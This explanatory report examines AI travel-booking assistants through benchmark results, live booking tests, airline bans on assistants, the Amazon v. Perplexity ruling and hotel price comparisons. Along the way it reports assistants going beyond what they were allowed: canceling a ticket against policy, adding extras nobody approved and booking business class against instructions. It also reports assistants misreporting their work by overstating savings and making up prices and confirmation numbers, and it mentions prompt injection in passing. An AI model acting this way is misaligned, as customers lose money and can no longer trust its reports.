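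Some of the failures in OpenRouter's records would matter a great deal to a real traveler. GPT-4o mini canceled a ticket against policy and promised a $208 refund, though it correctly refused in another run of the same task. In a third case, it downgraded five reservations correctly but told the customer this had saved $14,965, when it had saved $23,553.

The banking tasks are further from travel, but both involve rules scattered across many sources. Fare conditions, baggage rules and refund terms are often spread over several pages, and an assistant that misses one can book the wrong thing. A banking task draws on 18.6 documents on average. Finding the rules was only part of the problem, because at launch the best model succeeded only about 40% of the time even when Sierra gave it the right documents. Sierra also saw many models complete the expected actions and then add "helpful" extras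 that the customer had not approved. An assistant with that habit might add travel insurance to a booking.

Phone calls are harder still. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reports that models using text reached about 85% in early 2026, while voice assistants reached 26% to 38% with background noise, accents and interruptions. Mishearing one letter of a name or email address often stopped them at the identity check. An assistant that phones a small hotel could have the same trouble.

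### Planning a whole itinerary

In tests of itinerary planning, the assistant works for the traveler. The oldest of the three discussed here, TravelPlanner, has 1,225 requests with about three constraints each. In one version, the assistant must first collect the information with tools. In the other, which *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) calls the "sole-planning" setting, it receives the information and only writes the plan. A plan passes if it meets the traveler's hard constraints and a list of common-sense ones.

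TravelPlanner scores show how small faults add up. In the ReAct runs by Jeong and colleagues, the plans met 78.6% of the individual common-sense constraints, but only 16.1% of the plans met all of them, and 7.2% also met every hard constraint.

Systems built around the model have raised the pass rate considerably. ATLAS, the planner that keeps an explicit list of constraints, reached 35% on the main test set. HiMAP-Travel reached 52.65% with Qwen3-8B, a small model. Jeong and colleagues' step-by-step checking reached 65.6% with GPT-4o, though with the help of the filtered options. These systems run on small or older models, so their scores are better evidence of how well the methods work than of what the best models of late 2026 could do.

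*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, made the task more detailed, with 120 trips built from real data on Chinese cities. For each trip, the assistant can make up to 400 tool calls to search a database of about 7,700 records and must write a schedule timed to the minute, with every cost. Some obstacles appear only during the search, such as a flight with too few seats or a museum that closes on the planned day. Each trip has exactly one best solution.

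A program scores the result in two parts. The common-sense score covers eight areas, including opening hours, travel between places and correct sums. The other part checks whether the plan meets every requirement in the request. A plan counts as faultless only if both parts are perfect. The leaderboard that Qwen (2026) maintains, which also ranks the team's own models, had these four in front in its first update:

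| Model | Common-sense score | Plans meeting every stated requirement | Faultless plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.1% | 80.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.5% | 83.3% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 83.6% | 79.9% | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.3% | 70.9% | 22.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than GPT-5.2 on both partial scores but produced many more plans without faults, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in fewer trips. That is better for a traveler, since a plan with one serious fault may be as useless as a plan with three.

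The rise from 35.0% to 61.5% came within one update of the leaderboard, and companies have since released several stronger models. But newer models still produce many plans with faults, as GPT-5.6 did on TREK.

"Faultless" is a strict standard. One of DeepPlanning's eight areas is variety, so a plan can fail for offering too many similar activities, which a traveler might not mind. More seriously, Zhang and colleagues found that even the best models skipped necessary searches and often failed to revise an earlier choice when a later one conflicted with it. The models also had more trouble with obstacles they had to discover, such as closures, than with conditions stated in the request.

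### Reading web pages and planning around ten constraints

*WorldTravel* (2026), from researchers at ByteDance and the data company Humanlaya, tests whether reading or planning is the bigger obstacle. Its 150 trips are set in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence. Each trip has 10 to 23 constraints, many of which affect one another. For example, if the only museum slot is at 2 pm, that limits when the travelers can eat and which later tour they can join.

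Each model tried the trips in two ways. In one, it received the opening hours, prices and free slots as text. In the other, it had to find them in images of web pages that imitate real booking sites, where a gray button might be the only sign that a time has sold out. The table gives the share of plans with a schedule that would work:

| Model | Data as text | Data from web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 19.3% |
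| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.7% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.7% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0% | 2.7% |
| Doubao 1.8 Pro | 8.7% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.0% | 1.3% |

People who tried 30 of the trips produced workable schedules 77.9% of the time.

GPT-5.2 scored more than 13 percentage points lower when it had to read web pages, but planning was the larger obstacle. Even when the researchers supplied all the details in a structured form, the best model reached only 36.7%, so better reading alone would have left most of the plans unworkable.

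Mistakes also tended to cluster in the same plans, as they would when one badly timed visit pushes several later ones out of place. With the data as text, GPT-5.2 broke 21.9% of the scheduling constraints on average. If the violations had been independent, a plan with just ten constraints would have met them all about 8% of the time, but the actual rate was four times as high.

Performance fell as constraints were added, with a marked drop at around ten. If the assistant books only flights and a hotel, the example trip has well under ten constraints, mainly the budget, the arrival time and a room for all five nights. A museum visit with a timed ticket adds about four more: an available slot, the opening hours, enough time inside and enough time to get there. Two such visits would bring the total past ten.

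This is a limit of models from around the end of 2025, and the test exaggerates how often it would matter. The researchers removed tickets and blocked time slots, often until only one schedule worked. Most city breaks leave more room for error. The DeepPlanning scores also show how quickly models can improve from one generation to the next.

### Trying to book on live websites

A good plan is of little use if the assistant can't get through the booking form. The consultancy Bain tried to book with several large European and North American airlines and two large platforms, counting an attempt as a success if it reached the payment page. Bain does not say when it ran the test, but the results were online by April 2026.

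Bain used three kinds of tool: the platforms' own chatbot plug-ins, assistants with browser control, and chatbot-generated links to airline sites. None reached the payment page reliably, though attempts went better on the platforms than on airline sites. The low-cost airlines' simpler sites also helped, while results at the full-service airlines varied widely.

Some assistants with browser control got far into the booking process, but they were slow and often needed a person's help. They regularly got stuck on a calendar or fare menu and tried the same thing for 10 to 20 minutes before giving up and sending the user to a booking platform or price-comparison site. CAPTCHAs, two-factor logins, choices about bags and seats, and expired sessions also stopped them. Some sites block assistants on purpose.

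Bain advises companies and used the results to urge airlines to invest in systems that assistants can use, so it has a reason to stress the problem. But the failures it describes are specific and match the weaknesses of browser control.

The test also predates OpenAI's dots, Meta's Muse and Booking.com's Lola, which all arrived in September 2026, so its results may not apply to them. Single successes, such as Comet's Southwest booking, can't show how reliable an assistant is, because measuring a success rate requires many attempts on many sites.

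### What the tests leave out

No single test covers everything that can happen during a real booking.

| Test | Live prices | Real payment | Sellers that push back | Users who change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline tasks | No | No | No | Partly |
| TravelPlanner, DeepPlanning and WorldTravel | No | No | No | No |
| Trip+ | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bain's booking test | Yes | No | Yes | No |

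Tests with fixed prices make a plan look safer than it is. The only combination that fits the example trip costs $2,380, so a 1% rise before the assistant pays would put the trip over budget. Even tests that start from real data usually don't update it. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2026), for instance, saves the results of real travel searches so that every model gets the same ones.

None of the tests involved a real payment. An assistant in τ-bench can charge the wrong card, but only in an invented database, and Bain stopped at the payment page. So the tests don't show how often an assistant would book twice after a slow page or fail to notice that the bank had declined the card.

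The simulated tests leave out obstacles that sellers' websites can create, such as login codes, forced logouts and pre-ticked insurance boxes. Bain's assistants used real websites, which may explain much of the contrast between their frequent failures and the high scores on τ-bench, where the assistant can change a booking with one command.

Most planning tests also give the assistant the whole request at the start. HiMAP-Travel's success rate fell from about 53% with complete requests to 44% when the conditions arrived over two turns and 37% over three. In τ-bench, the simulated customer can add a request partway through, but its instructions lead to a single correct outcome. Trip+, by Chen and colleagues, includes changes of plan, but only within a fixed dataset covering 40 cities.

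Combining these features in one test is difficult because realistic tests are hard to repeat. Measuring pass^k requires running the same task several times, but fares on a live site may change between attempts. A tester could save the offers available at each attempt and judge the assistant's choice against those. Payment would still be a problem, since the tester would have to buy a ticket in every full test and then seek a refund.

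## Reaching sellers, and sellers that refuse assistants

Some of the failures in Bain's booking test occurred largely because sites deliberately blocked the assistants. A seller can refuse assistants through technical barriers, a rule in its terms, or both. A rule alone is riskier for the user, because the assistant may complete a checkout it had no permission to use, and the user may learn of the rule only when the seller cancels the booking.

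### How a website recognizes an assistant

Every request from a browser to a website carries a short label, the user-agent string, which identifies the browser. An assistant can name itself there, and the site can then admit it or turn it away. But any program can send Chrome's label, so sites also look for other signs of automation, such as a connection from a data center or pages opened faster than a person could read them. A visitor that looks automated gets a CAPTCHA, a request for a login code or an error page.

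These signs are unreliable, so a filter strict enough to keep out thieves testing stolen passwords also turns away some paying customers.

A digital signature is better evidence. The company that runs the assistant signs each request with a secret key, and the seller checks the signature with a matching public key that the company publishes. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, notes that some assistants running in the cloud now sign their traffic. Others work inside the customer's browser or phone, so the seller may see only an ordinary logged-in customer.

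A signature identifies the operator but doesn't show what the user allowed. Loosemore therefore wants sellers to check two more things before any consequential action. The customer's permission must cover that exact action and still be valid, and the action must meet the seller's own rules, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation before anything irreversible. Those rules also protect the customer when an assistant doesn't identify itself.

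Anyone can usually search for a flight without an account, but spending miles or using a saved card requires logging in. The user can give the assistant the password, or log in personally and let the assistant take over the open session. The second option keeps the password from the assistant, but the assistant can still do most of what the account allows. In early November 2026, Bank of America warned customers never to share user IDs and passwords with assistants (Smalley, 2026, *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats*).

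### Official channels

An approved partner doesn't need to pass any of these tests, because the seller gives it access to a programming interface under a contract. The contract typically specifies what the partner may show, how many searches it may run and who deals with changes. The hotel bookings in Google's AI Mode depend on such partners.

A seller may let an assistant search without letting it book. *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) describes a Southwest plugin that lets ChatGPT users browse the airline's flights and then continue to its website. The plugin doesn't by itself give another assistant, such as Comet, permission to use Southwest's checkout.

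Large US airlines had taken quite different positions by November 2026. The table draws on Cross and on the website terms of American Airlines.

| Airline | Position on outside assistants |
|---|---|
| United | Forbids them to book, change tickets or buy anything without permission |
| Delta | Has no partnership that lets them book; offers its own assistant, Delta Concierge |
| American | Requires written permission from any service provider that uses its site |
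| Southwest | Lets ChatGPT users browse flights through a plugin and continue to its website |

American Airlines also reserves the right to block a customer from its site if someone else books for them in breach of the terms.

### When a seller is missing from the search

The only acceptable plan for the example trip cost $2,380 and used the outer hotel. Suppose another airline, which blocks assistants, sells flights for $1,210, including bags, and lands at 3:30 pm. With the central hotel at $1,125, the trip would cost $2,335. The travelers would save $45 and stay where they wanted to, but the assistant's plan would not include this option.

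The average cost of leaving out a seller is the chance that it has the best offer, multiplied by how much better that offer is than the next best. If an airline has the best flight on one trip in ten, and beats the next best by $150 when it does, leaving it out costs an average of $15 a trip. The cost is much higher on a route where the missing airline runs the only nonstop flight.

If the assistant finds no flight that fits, it should write "no flight that I could see meets your limits" rather than "no flight meets your limits". Otherwise, the user might raise the budget unnecessarily.

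A useful report names the missing seller, gives the reason and explains what the user can do about it. The reason matters because a page that timed out may work an hour later, while a ban will still be there. For the example trip, the assistant could write:

> I compared flights from five airlines. A sixth flies this route, but it doesn't allow assistants, so I have no price from it. Could you check its website for your dates before I book? A fare below $1,275 with bags would leave enough for the central hotel.

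The assistant can produce this report only if it has a full list of sellers. Such a list is feasible for flights, since few airlines serve any one route and their schedules are public. A city may have hundreds of hotels, so for hotels the assistant can only name the platforms it searched.

An assistant shouldn't pose as a person when a seller refuses assistants. It might find a better fare that way, but the user would bear the risk of a canceled ticket without having agreed to it.

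### United's ban

On November 11, 2026, United Airlines changed its contract of carriage, the agreement that passengers accept when they buy a ticket. Its list of prohibited practices now includes "The use of AI Agents to make, modify or service a Ticket" (Schlappig, 2026, *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*). The clause also forbids passengers to buy any other service or product through an assistant. According to Cross, United may cancel a reservation that breaks the rule.

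United's definition of an AI agent includes AI-enabled browsers and any other software that acts even partly on its own to search for, book or manage something United sells. It applies whether or not the passenger supervises or approves each action, so an approval step doesn't make a booking acceptable to United. Buying the ticket by hand doesn't help either if an assistant later changes the flight or pays for a bag.

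United's website terms go further than the contract. According to *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* (Southern, 2026), they let search engines index public pages but require written permission for assistants. They also bar "grounding", which means using United's data as the basis for an AI system's answers. A chatbot could therefore break the terms just by reading out a fare from United's site.

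Going through a platform doesn't avoid the ban. United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) announces restrictions on access through the airline's own site and app and "indirectly via travel agencies and aggregators". Comet's partnership with Expedia doesn't in itself give it United's permission. Vasile (2026), in *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers*, calls this the first such move by a US airline. United has encouraged other companies to consider similar measures.

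#### United's reasons

United gives two reasons in its statement. The first is security. A customer who shares a login may expose personal information, and the assistant may make unintended purchases, change the account or spend the customer's miles. These are real risks. Prompt injection could make a logged-in assistant act against its user, and the airline would probably get the complaint.

But the rule covers more than this risk, because it also applies to an assistant that books without a United account and to one that asks for confirmation before it pays.

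The second reason is federal regulation. At check-in, a passenger has to acknowledge that their bags contain no banned substances such as explosives, and United argues that an automated answer could violate federal rules. That is a good reason to keep assistants away from the declaration but a weak reason to ban them from booking, because an assistant could book the flight and leave check-in to the traveler.

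Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst, suggested a third reason in the CBS News report *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026; excerpted on Slashdot under the same title). He said United already has to deal with Google, price-comparison sites and booking platforms, and doesn't want another, possibly more powerful, intermediary. Searches also cost airlines money, and assistants run a lot of them. An assistant that tries 40 date combinations for one traveler runs 40 searches for at most one sale.

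Cross attributes much the same argument to United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, though without quoting him. United's statement doesn't mention intermediaries or search costs.

#### Objections from travelers

Schlappig, who writes about airline loyalty programs, doubts that United's real motive is to protect customers. He also warns that the wording could apply to award search tools, which look for seats travelers can book with miles. The definition covers software that only searches, but the clause he quotes prohibits using it for tickets and purchases. So the scope of the ban depends partly on the website terms and on how United enforces them.

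On Slashdot, a technology discussion site, one reader compared United's policy to banks' rules against sharing passwords. Another called the comparison "insane", because people don't shop for a new bank every other day, and travelers have always relied on agents and automated booking systems. A third replied that the people who used to handle the money could be held accountable, and asked who would pay if an assistant upgraded a ticket to first class at 20 times the price.

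A few forum comments are weak evidence of what passengers in general think. Many passengers may not mind the ban, since two-thirds of travelers in Expedia's survey wouldn't trust an assistant to buy or book for them.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

United put its ban in a contract. Amazon had earlier tried to use anti-hacking law to keep an assistant out, and the case led to the first federal appeals court ruling on how that law applies to assistants.

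Before Perplexity released its assistant, Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognize and block Comet, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which prohibits unauthorized access to protected computers, and under a similar California law. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that threatened Amazon's advertising and upselling.

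On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while the case is pending. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" of a violation, because Perplexity had continued after Amazon told it by letter to stop. She barred Perplexity from using assistants to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, put the injunction on hold.

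Perplexity argued in its opening brief of April 1 that an assistant shopping on a user's instructions acts no differently from a person using a web browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). On August 4, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction, holding that Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. It sent the case back to the lower court and in September refused to reconsider its decision.

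#### Who "accesses" the site

The dispute was over the word "access". Both laws concern access without permission, so Amazon had to show that Perplexity, and not just its users, had accessed Amazon's computers.

Judge Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a Ninth Circuit decision from 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that collected people's Facebook data with their consent. The court held that the company broke the law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop, because the users' consent couldn't override Facebook's refusal. On that reasoning, Comet's access to Amazon would be unlawful after Amazon's letter, whatever Comet's users wanted.

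ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the Ninth Circuit's description of how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating Amazon's site. It depends on both the user's direction and those instructions. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers".

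As a rough comparison, if someone describes their screen over the phone and a helper explains where to click, most people would say the person at the screen is visiting the website.

Kieran McCarthy had called the March decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to assistants, and he wrote in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) that the appeals court seemed to agree. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the CFAA, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. A broad reading would matter beyond shopping, because the CFAA allows for criminal penalties as well as civil claims.

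#### What the ruling leaves open

In ruling on the injunction, the panel assessed Amazon's chances of winning and did not decide the case. It also noted limits to its holding, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026).

It's unclear whether this reasoning extends to assistants that run in the cloud. Comet operates a browser on the user's own computer, whereas an OpenAI dot has its own computer, so a seller's site may receive its requests from OpenAI's machines. That is closer to giving a helper a password and letting them log in from their own home. A court could still decide that the user is the one accessing the site, but it couldn't rely on the same facts.

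Contract claims are another open question, probably the most important one for travelers. The injunction rested on the two anti-hacking laws, which cover unauthorized access to a computer, not broken agreements. A passenger who buys a United ticket accepts the contract of carriage, which United can enforce without the CFAA. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning may even help a seller with a contract claim, because if the user is the one visiting the site, the user is also the obvious person to hold to its terms.

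It's less clear whether a seller could sue the company behind the assistant for breach of contract. That could depend on whether the company itself had accepted the seller's terms, for example by opening an account to test its product.

The ruling also doesn't require anyone to serve assistants, and Amazon can still try to detect and block Comet. It binds only the federal courts in the Ninth Circuit's region, so a court elsewhere could read the CFAA differently.

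### Should sellers be able to refuse?

For travelers, the main argument against refusal is that it reduces choice and competition. An assistant can compare more offers than most people have the patience to, and a seller that refuses it makes its own prices harder to compare. The concern is greater when the seller has its own assistant. Delta Concierge, for example, can book and change flights for travelers who log in to their Delta accounts, but Delta has little reason to let it recommend a cheaper flight on United.

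Sellers answer that when an assistant goes wrong, they have to deal with hijacked accounts, disputed charges and calls from customers whose assistant booked the wrong date, and they can't fix the software that caused the trouble. Airlines also fear losing control over prices, extras and loyalty programs. Aviation Week's *AI Airline Retailing* includes a warning from the hotel business, where many companies are said to have given booking platforms too much power decades ago in return for short-term sales. This can affect travelers too, because a powerful intermediary can charge commissions that end up in the price.

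The security arguments support conditions better than a complete ban. A seller could admit assistants that sign their requests, carry proof of the user's permission and stop at a spending limit, as Loosemore proposes, and leave safety declarations to the passenger. This would address most of the risks United lists, but not the worry about intermediaries, which reflects a legitimate business interest that is mostly the airline's own. Southwest kept its fares off most booking platforms for decades for similar reasons, and travelers could still buy from it directly.

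A ban is also hard to enforce evenly. A seller that can block only the assistants that identify themselves gives the others a reason to stay hidden, and then has less information when something goes wrong. Raj Ananthanpillai, who runs the identity verification company Trua, told Smalley that blocking "just delays the inevitable" and argued for verified identity tokens. The problem he describes is real, though his company could profit from the tokens.

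Legislation could stop some sellers from refusing assistants. A June 2026 summary from the Office of Senator Warner, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), describes a draft US bill that would let people appoint an assistant to act for them online and in their best interests. The bill would require large online platforms to give such assistants access. Whether this covers an airline's booking site would depend on how the final text defines those platforms.

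### Before an assistant books with a seller

A user can avoid most of the trouble by checking a few things before the assistant reaches the checkout:

- Search the seller's website terms and the conditions of the ticket or room for "AI", "automated" and "agent". An airline may put its rule in either document, and an old answer may be out of date.
- Find out which airline's conditions apply to the ticket, even if a platform sells it.
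- If the assistant's maker advertises a partnership with the seller, check whether it covers booking or only search. The seller's own website is the best place to confirm this, since the assistant may be wrong about its own permissions.
- Use guest checkout where possible. If the booking needs an account, log in personally, remove saved cards that the assistant doesn't need, and log out afterward.
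- Don't let the assistant buy a nonrefundable hotel room that depends on a flight the airline might cancel. On the example trip, that mistake could put $1,000 at risk.
- Complete check-in and any safety declaration personally.

If a seller forbids assistants, the traveler can still use one to plan the rest of the trip and then book that seller's flight by hand. With United, the traveler should also make any later changes to the ticket, including seats and bags, without the assistant.

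## Comparing prices when sources disagree

Even if every seller gives the assistant access to its site, the assistant may find the same hotel room at three prices on three sites. Sometimes one of the prices is wrong. More often, each is correct for a slightly different offer, and the assistant has to find out how the offers differ before it can compare the prices.

In its instructions for grading search assistants, *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) counts two sources as conflicting if they contradict each other on a core fact or give significantly different numbers, but not if one just gives more detail. By that standard, "$180 a night plus a $20 resort fee" and "$200 a night" agree. A program that compared only the first number on each page would wrongly report a $20 saving.

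### Why one room or seat has several prices

| Cause | Example | How the assistant can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Expired stored fare | A comparison site shows a fare it saved three hours ago. | The price changes on the seller's own page. |
| Seats sold since the search | Someone else buys the last seats at the lowest fare. | The checkout shows a higher fare for the same flight. |
| Missing fees | One site adds the resort fee only at checkout. | The final total is more than the nightly rate times the number of nights. |
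| Different cancellation terms | One price is nonrefundable and the other isn't. | The conditions of the two rates differ. |
| Currency conversion | One site converts euros at yesterday's rate or adds a margin. | The seller will charge in a different currency from the one on the page. |
| Member price | The lower rate is only for members of the hotel's loyalty program. | The price rises when the assistant logs out. |
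| Mismatched room types | "Double room" means a courtyard view on one site and a sea view on another. | The room's name, size or beds don't match the hotel's own description. |

Prices can differ for several reasons at once. For example, one site may show a nonrefundable member rate in euros while another shows a flexible public rate in dollars. None of these reasons requires an intent to deceive.

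### How airline fares reach booking sites

An airline divides the seats in a cabin into booking classes, each with its own fare and conditions, and closes the cheaper classes as they sell. It files most of its fares with ATPCO, a company that collects fares from airlines and passes them to distribution systems such as Amadeus and Sabre. These systems combine the fares with timetables and the number of seats left in each class, then send the results to booking platforms. Many airlines also send platforms complete offers through their own APIs, and may keep some fares for those APIs or their own websites.

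Live price requests take time and cost money, so platforms and comparison sites often save the results of recent searches and show them to later visitors. By then, the fare may be gone. The site usually checks again when a customer picks a flight, which is why a price can jump between the results page and the checkout.

The number of travelers can also change the fare. The flights for the example trip cost $620 per person before bags. If the airline has only one seat left at that fare and the next class costs $680, a search for one person shows $620, but a search for two usually shows $680 each. An assistant that searched for one person and doubled the result would report a total of $1,240, when the travelers would pay $1,360.

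Assistants often get their prices from intermediaries rather than from the airline. Bain gave three language models 60 flight requests that didn't name an airline, and the models went directly to airline websites only about 5% of the time. They frequently sent users to a booking platform even when the models' first choice was a particular airline.

### Three quotes for one hotel room

Suppose the assistant finds another hotel for the example trip and gets three quotes for the same double room.

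- Quote A is $149 a night, plus 13% tax on the room and $125 in fees.
- Quote B is €158 a night, including tax, and is nonrefundable. The seller charges in euros, at $1.15 per euro, and the travelers' card issuer adds 3% for a foreign purchase.
- Quote C is $192 a night with everything included and free cancellation.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised rate per night | $149 | €158 ($181.70) | $192 |
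| Five nights | $745.00 | $908.50 | $960.00 |
| Tax not in the rate | $96.85 | – | – |
| Fees not in the rate | $125.00 | – | – |
| Card charge | – | $27.26 | – |
| All-in price | $966.85 | $935.76 | $960.00 |

The hotels rank A, B, C from cheapest to most expensive by advertised rate, but B, C, A by all-in price. All three fit the budget, because the flights cost $1,380 with bags and leave $1,020 for the hotel.

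A partial calculation can be as misleading as none. If the assistant adds A's tax but misses the fees, it gets $841.85 and recommends A as the cheapest quote by more than $90, when A is actually the most expensive.

The card issuer adds B's foreign purchase fee, so the fee won't appear on the hotel's page and is easy to miss. The assistant has to know which card the travelers will use, because B would cost $908.50 on a card without that fee. The exchange rate matters too, since B would cost as much as C at about $1.18 per euro.

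Models have more trouble when pricing rules interact. *PricingLogic* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 300 questions based on 42 real tourism pricing policies. The models did much worse on package tours with overlapping discounts than on basic prices for different types of customer. They misread rules and made arithmetic mistakes, so a calculator would solve only part of the problem.

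### When free cancellation is worth $24.24

C costs $24.24 more than B, but the travelers can cancel it. C also costs less than A, so A is the worst choice whatever its cancellation terms.

Let p be the chance that the travelers cancel in time for a full refund. B costs $935.76 whether they go or not. C costs $960 if they go and nothing if they cancel, which averages (1 − p) × $960. The two are equal when:

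p = $24.24 / $960 ≈ 2.5%

C therefore costs less on average if the chance of canceling is more than about 2.5%. At 10%, C costs an average of $864, which is $71.76 less than B. At 1%, B is $14.64 cheaper.

Only cancellations before C's deadline count. If the deadline is two days before arrival and a traveler falls ill the day before, the travelers lose their money at either rate. If they already have insurance that would refund half of B, the break-even chance rises to about 4.9%.

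Other considerations favor C. The travelers can rebook if the hotel lowers its price, and they may reasonably pay a little extra to avoid a small chance of losing $936. The assistant can do the calculation, but it doesn't have the travelers' own estimate of how likely they are to cancel, so it should ask, for example, "Is there more than a one in 40 chance that you'll cancel?"

### What US sellers have to show

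US rules require sellers to advertise more complete prices than many once did, but the rules for flights and lodging differ. Both sets of rules were still in force in early December 2026.

| Charge | Advertised flight price | Advertised lodging price |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Must include them | May leave them out at first |
| Mandatory fees set by the seller | Must include them | Must include them |
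| Optional extras, such as checked bags or trip protection | May leave them out | May leave them out |

#### Flights

The flight rule, the Full Fare Rule, dates from 2011. It requires airlines and ticket agents to display the total price more prominently and in larger type than any of its parts. It also covers a hotel stay that customers must buy together with a flight.

A base fare can be very different from the total price. *It could soon be harder to see the full price* (Petrow-Cohen, 2026) describes a JetBlue flight from Los Angeles to London with a base fare of $21. Taxes and fees added $328, including a $290 fee from the airline. An assistant that mistook the base fare for the full price would miss 94% of the cost.

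In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation proposed letting sellers display taxes and fees as prominently as the total price (*Enhancing Flexibility of Air Fare Price Advertising*, 2026). It is also considering repealing the rule entirely. The department extended the comment deadline to August 21 (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026) but had not issued a final rule by early December. Even the milder change could cause trouble for an assistant with browser control, because two prices of the same size are easier to confuse.

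Two airline associations, Airlines for America and IATA, want to remove the requirement to include taxes. They argue that the rule hides the government's share of the price and is stricter than the rules for other industries. The Travel Technology Association wants to keep the rule and says the rule allows accurate comparisons across airlines and booking channels.

Some evidence suggests that the display affects what people pay. In a comment on the proposal, Sullivan (2026) cites a 2020 study by the economists Sebastien Bradley and Naomi Feldman, which found that airlines passed on 75 cents less of each dollar of tax to customers after the rule took effect. This suggests that customers had given taxes less attention when they appeared later.

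If the department repealed the rule, a 1970 tax law would still require flight advertisements to show a total that includes certain taxes. The law's maximum penalty is $100 per violation, and the department notes that the law doesn't address fees set by airlines, which made up most of the gap in the JetBlue example. The department could still act against individual sellers for deceptive displays.

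The rules are less helpful on extras. In February 2026, a federal appeals court struck down a 2024 rule on disclosing bag, change and cancellation fees. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told a Senate hearing on December 2 that a ban on charging extra to seat young children near their parents would be final by the end of the year (Vasile, 2026, *DOT to Ban Extra Fees For Family Seating on Flights*). United, Delta, Southwest and Allegiant don't currently guarantee free adjacent seats for children, so an assistant comparing fares for a family needs to add any seat charges.

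#### Hotels and other short stays

The lodging rule is part of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* (2025), which took effect on May 12, 2025. It also covers tickets for live events.

The FTC's *Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees Frequently Asked Questions* explains how the agency's staff interpret the rule. A resort that charges $199 a night and a mandatory $39 fee must advertise $238. An extra that a seller adds through a pre-ticked box also counts as mandatory. If a site shows both a member price and the price open to everyone, the public price must be more prominent. The rule also covers platforms and travel agents. Before asking for payment, the seller must show the taxes and the final amount.

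If the rule applied to quote A and its $125 in fees were mandatory, the seller would have to advertise $174 a night instead of $149. A would still have the lowest advertised rate and the highest all-in price, because the seller could disclose the tax later. So an assistant can't rely on the advertised price even when a seller follows the rule. The FTC's guide doesn't address hotels abroad, and the travelers shouldn't assume that a foreign hotel's website will follow the rule.

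### Errors the assistant adds

An assistant can misreport information from a correct page. Some of these errors occur when it reads the page, and models in the WorldTravel test did worse when they had to get their data from web pages. Others occur when the assistant combines its findings.

Merged values are particularly hard to notice. Suppose the assistant combines the $149 rate from quote A with "everything included, free cancellation" from quote C and reports a refundable room for $745. Each detail appears on a real page, but no seller offers that combination.

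Dates and times cause similar problems. "04/05" means April 5 on a US site and May 4 on many European ones. A flight that leaves New York on Thursday evening usually lands in Europe on Friday, so it would miss the example trip's deadline by most of a day. If C's free cancellation ends at 11:59 pm in Paris, the travelers in New York normally have only until 5:59 pm their time.

An assistant may also invent a detail outright. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested for this on τ-bench's airline and shopping tasks. The three researchers work for Amadeus. They measured how often everything the assistant told the customer about prices, flights and other data matched what it had retrieved:

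| Model | Airline tasks | Shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99% | 97% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 91% | 91% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 45% | 59% |

Mistral Large 3 made up prices, confirmation numbers and flight details. A run with these errors could still count as a success if the final database was correct. When Cao and colleagues also required accurate statements, compliance with policy and respect for the customer's wishes, 78% of the airline runs that had counted as successes for Mistral Large 3 failed, as did about 27% of those for GPT-5.

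GPT-5 graded the runs, including its own. The researchers checked all 131 airline runs it had marked as flawed successes and agreed with about 94% to 95% of the verdicts. GPT-5 therefore rarely flagged a run wrongly, but the check does not show how many errors it missed.

Models can also get a fact right and then fail to act on it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a run in which DeepSeek-V3 stated that the return flight should leave from Seattle, then booked it from San Francisco. In another run, o4-mini booked business class when instructed to book the cheapest economy flight. Both models are old by late 2026, but the examples show why the assistant should check the completed form as well as its notes.

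To tell an assistant's error from a source's error, someone has to reopen the source. If the page shows the wrong price, the error came from the source. If it shows the right price, the assistant probably misread or changed it, unless the page has been updated since. A copy of the page saved when the assistant read it shows where the error came from.

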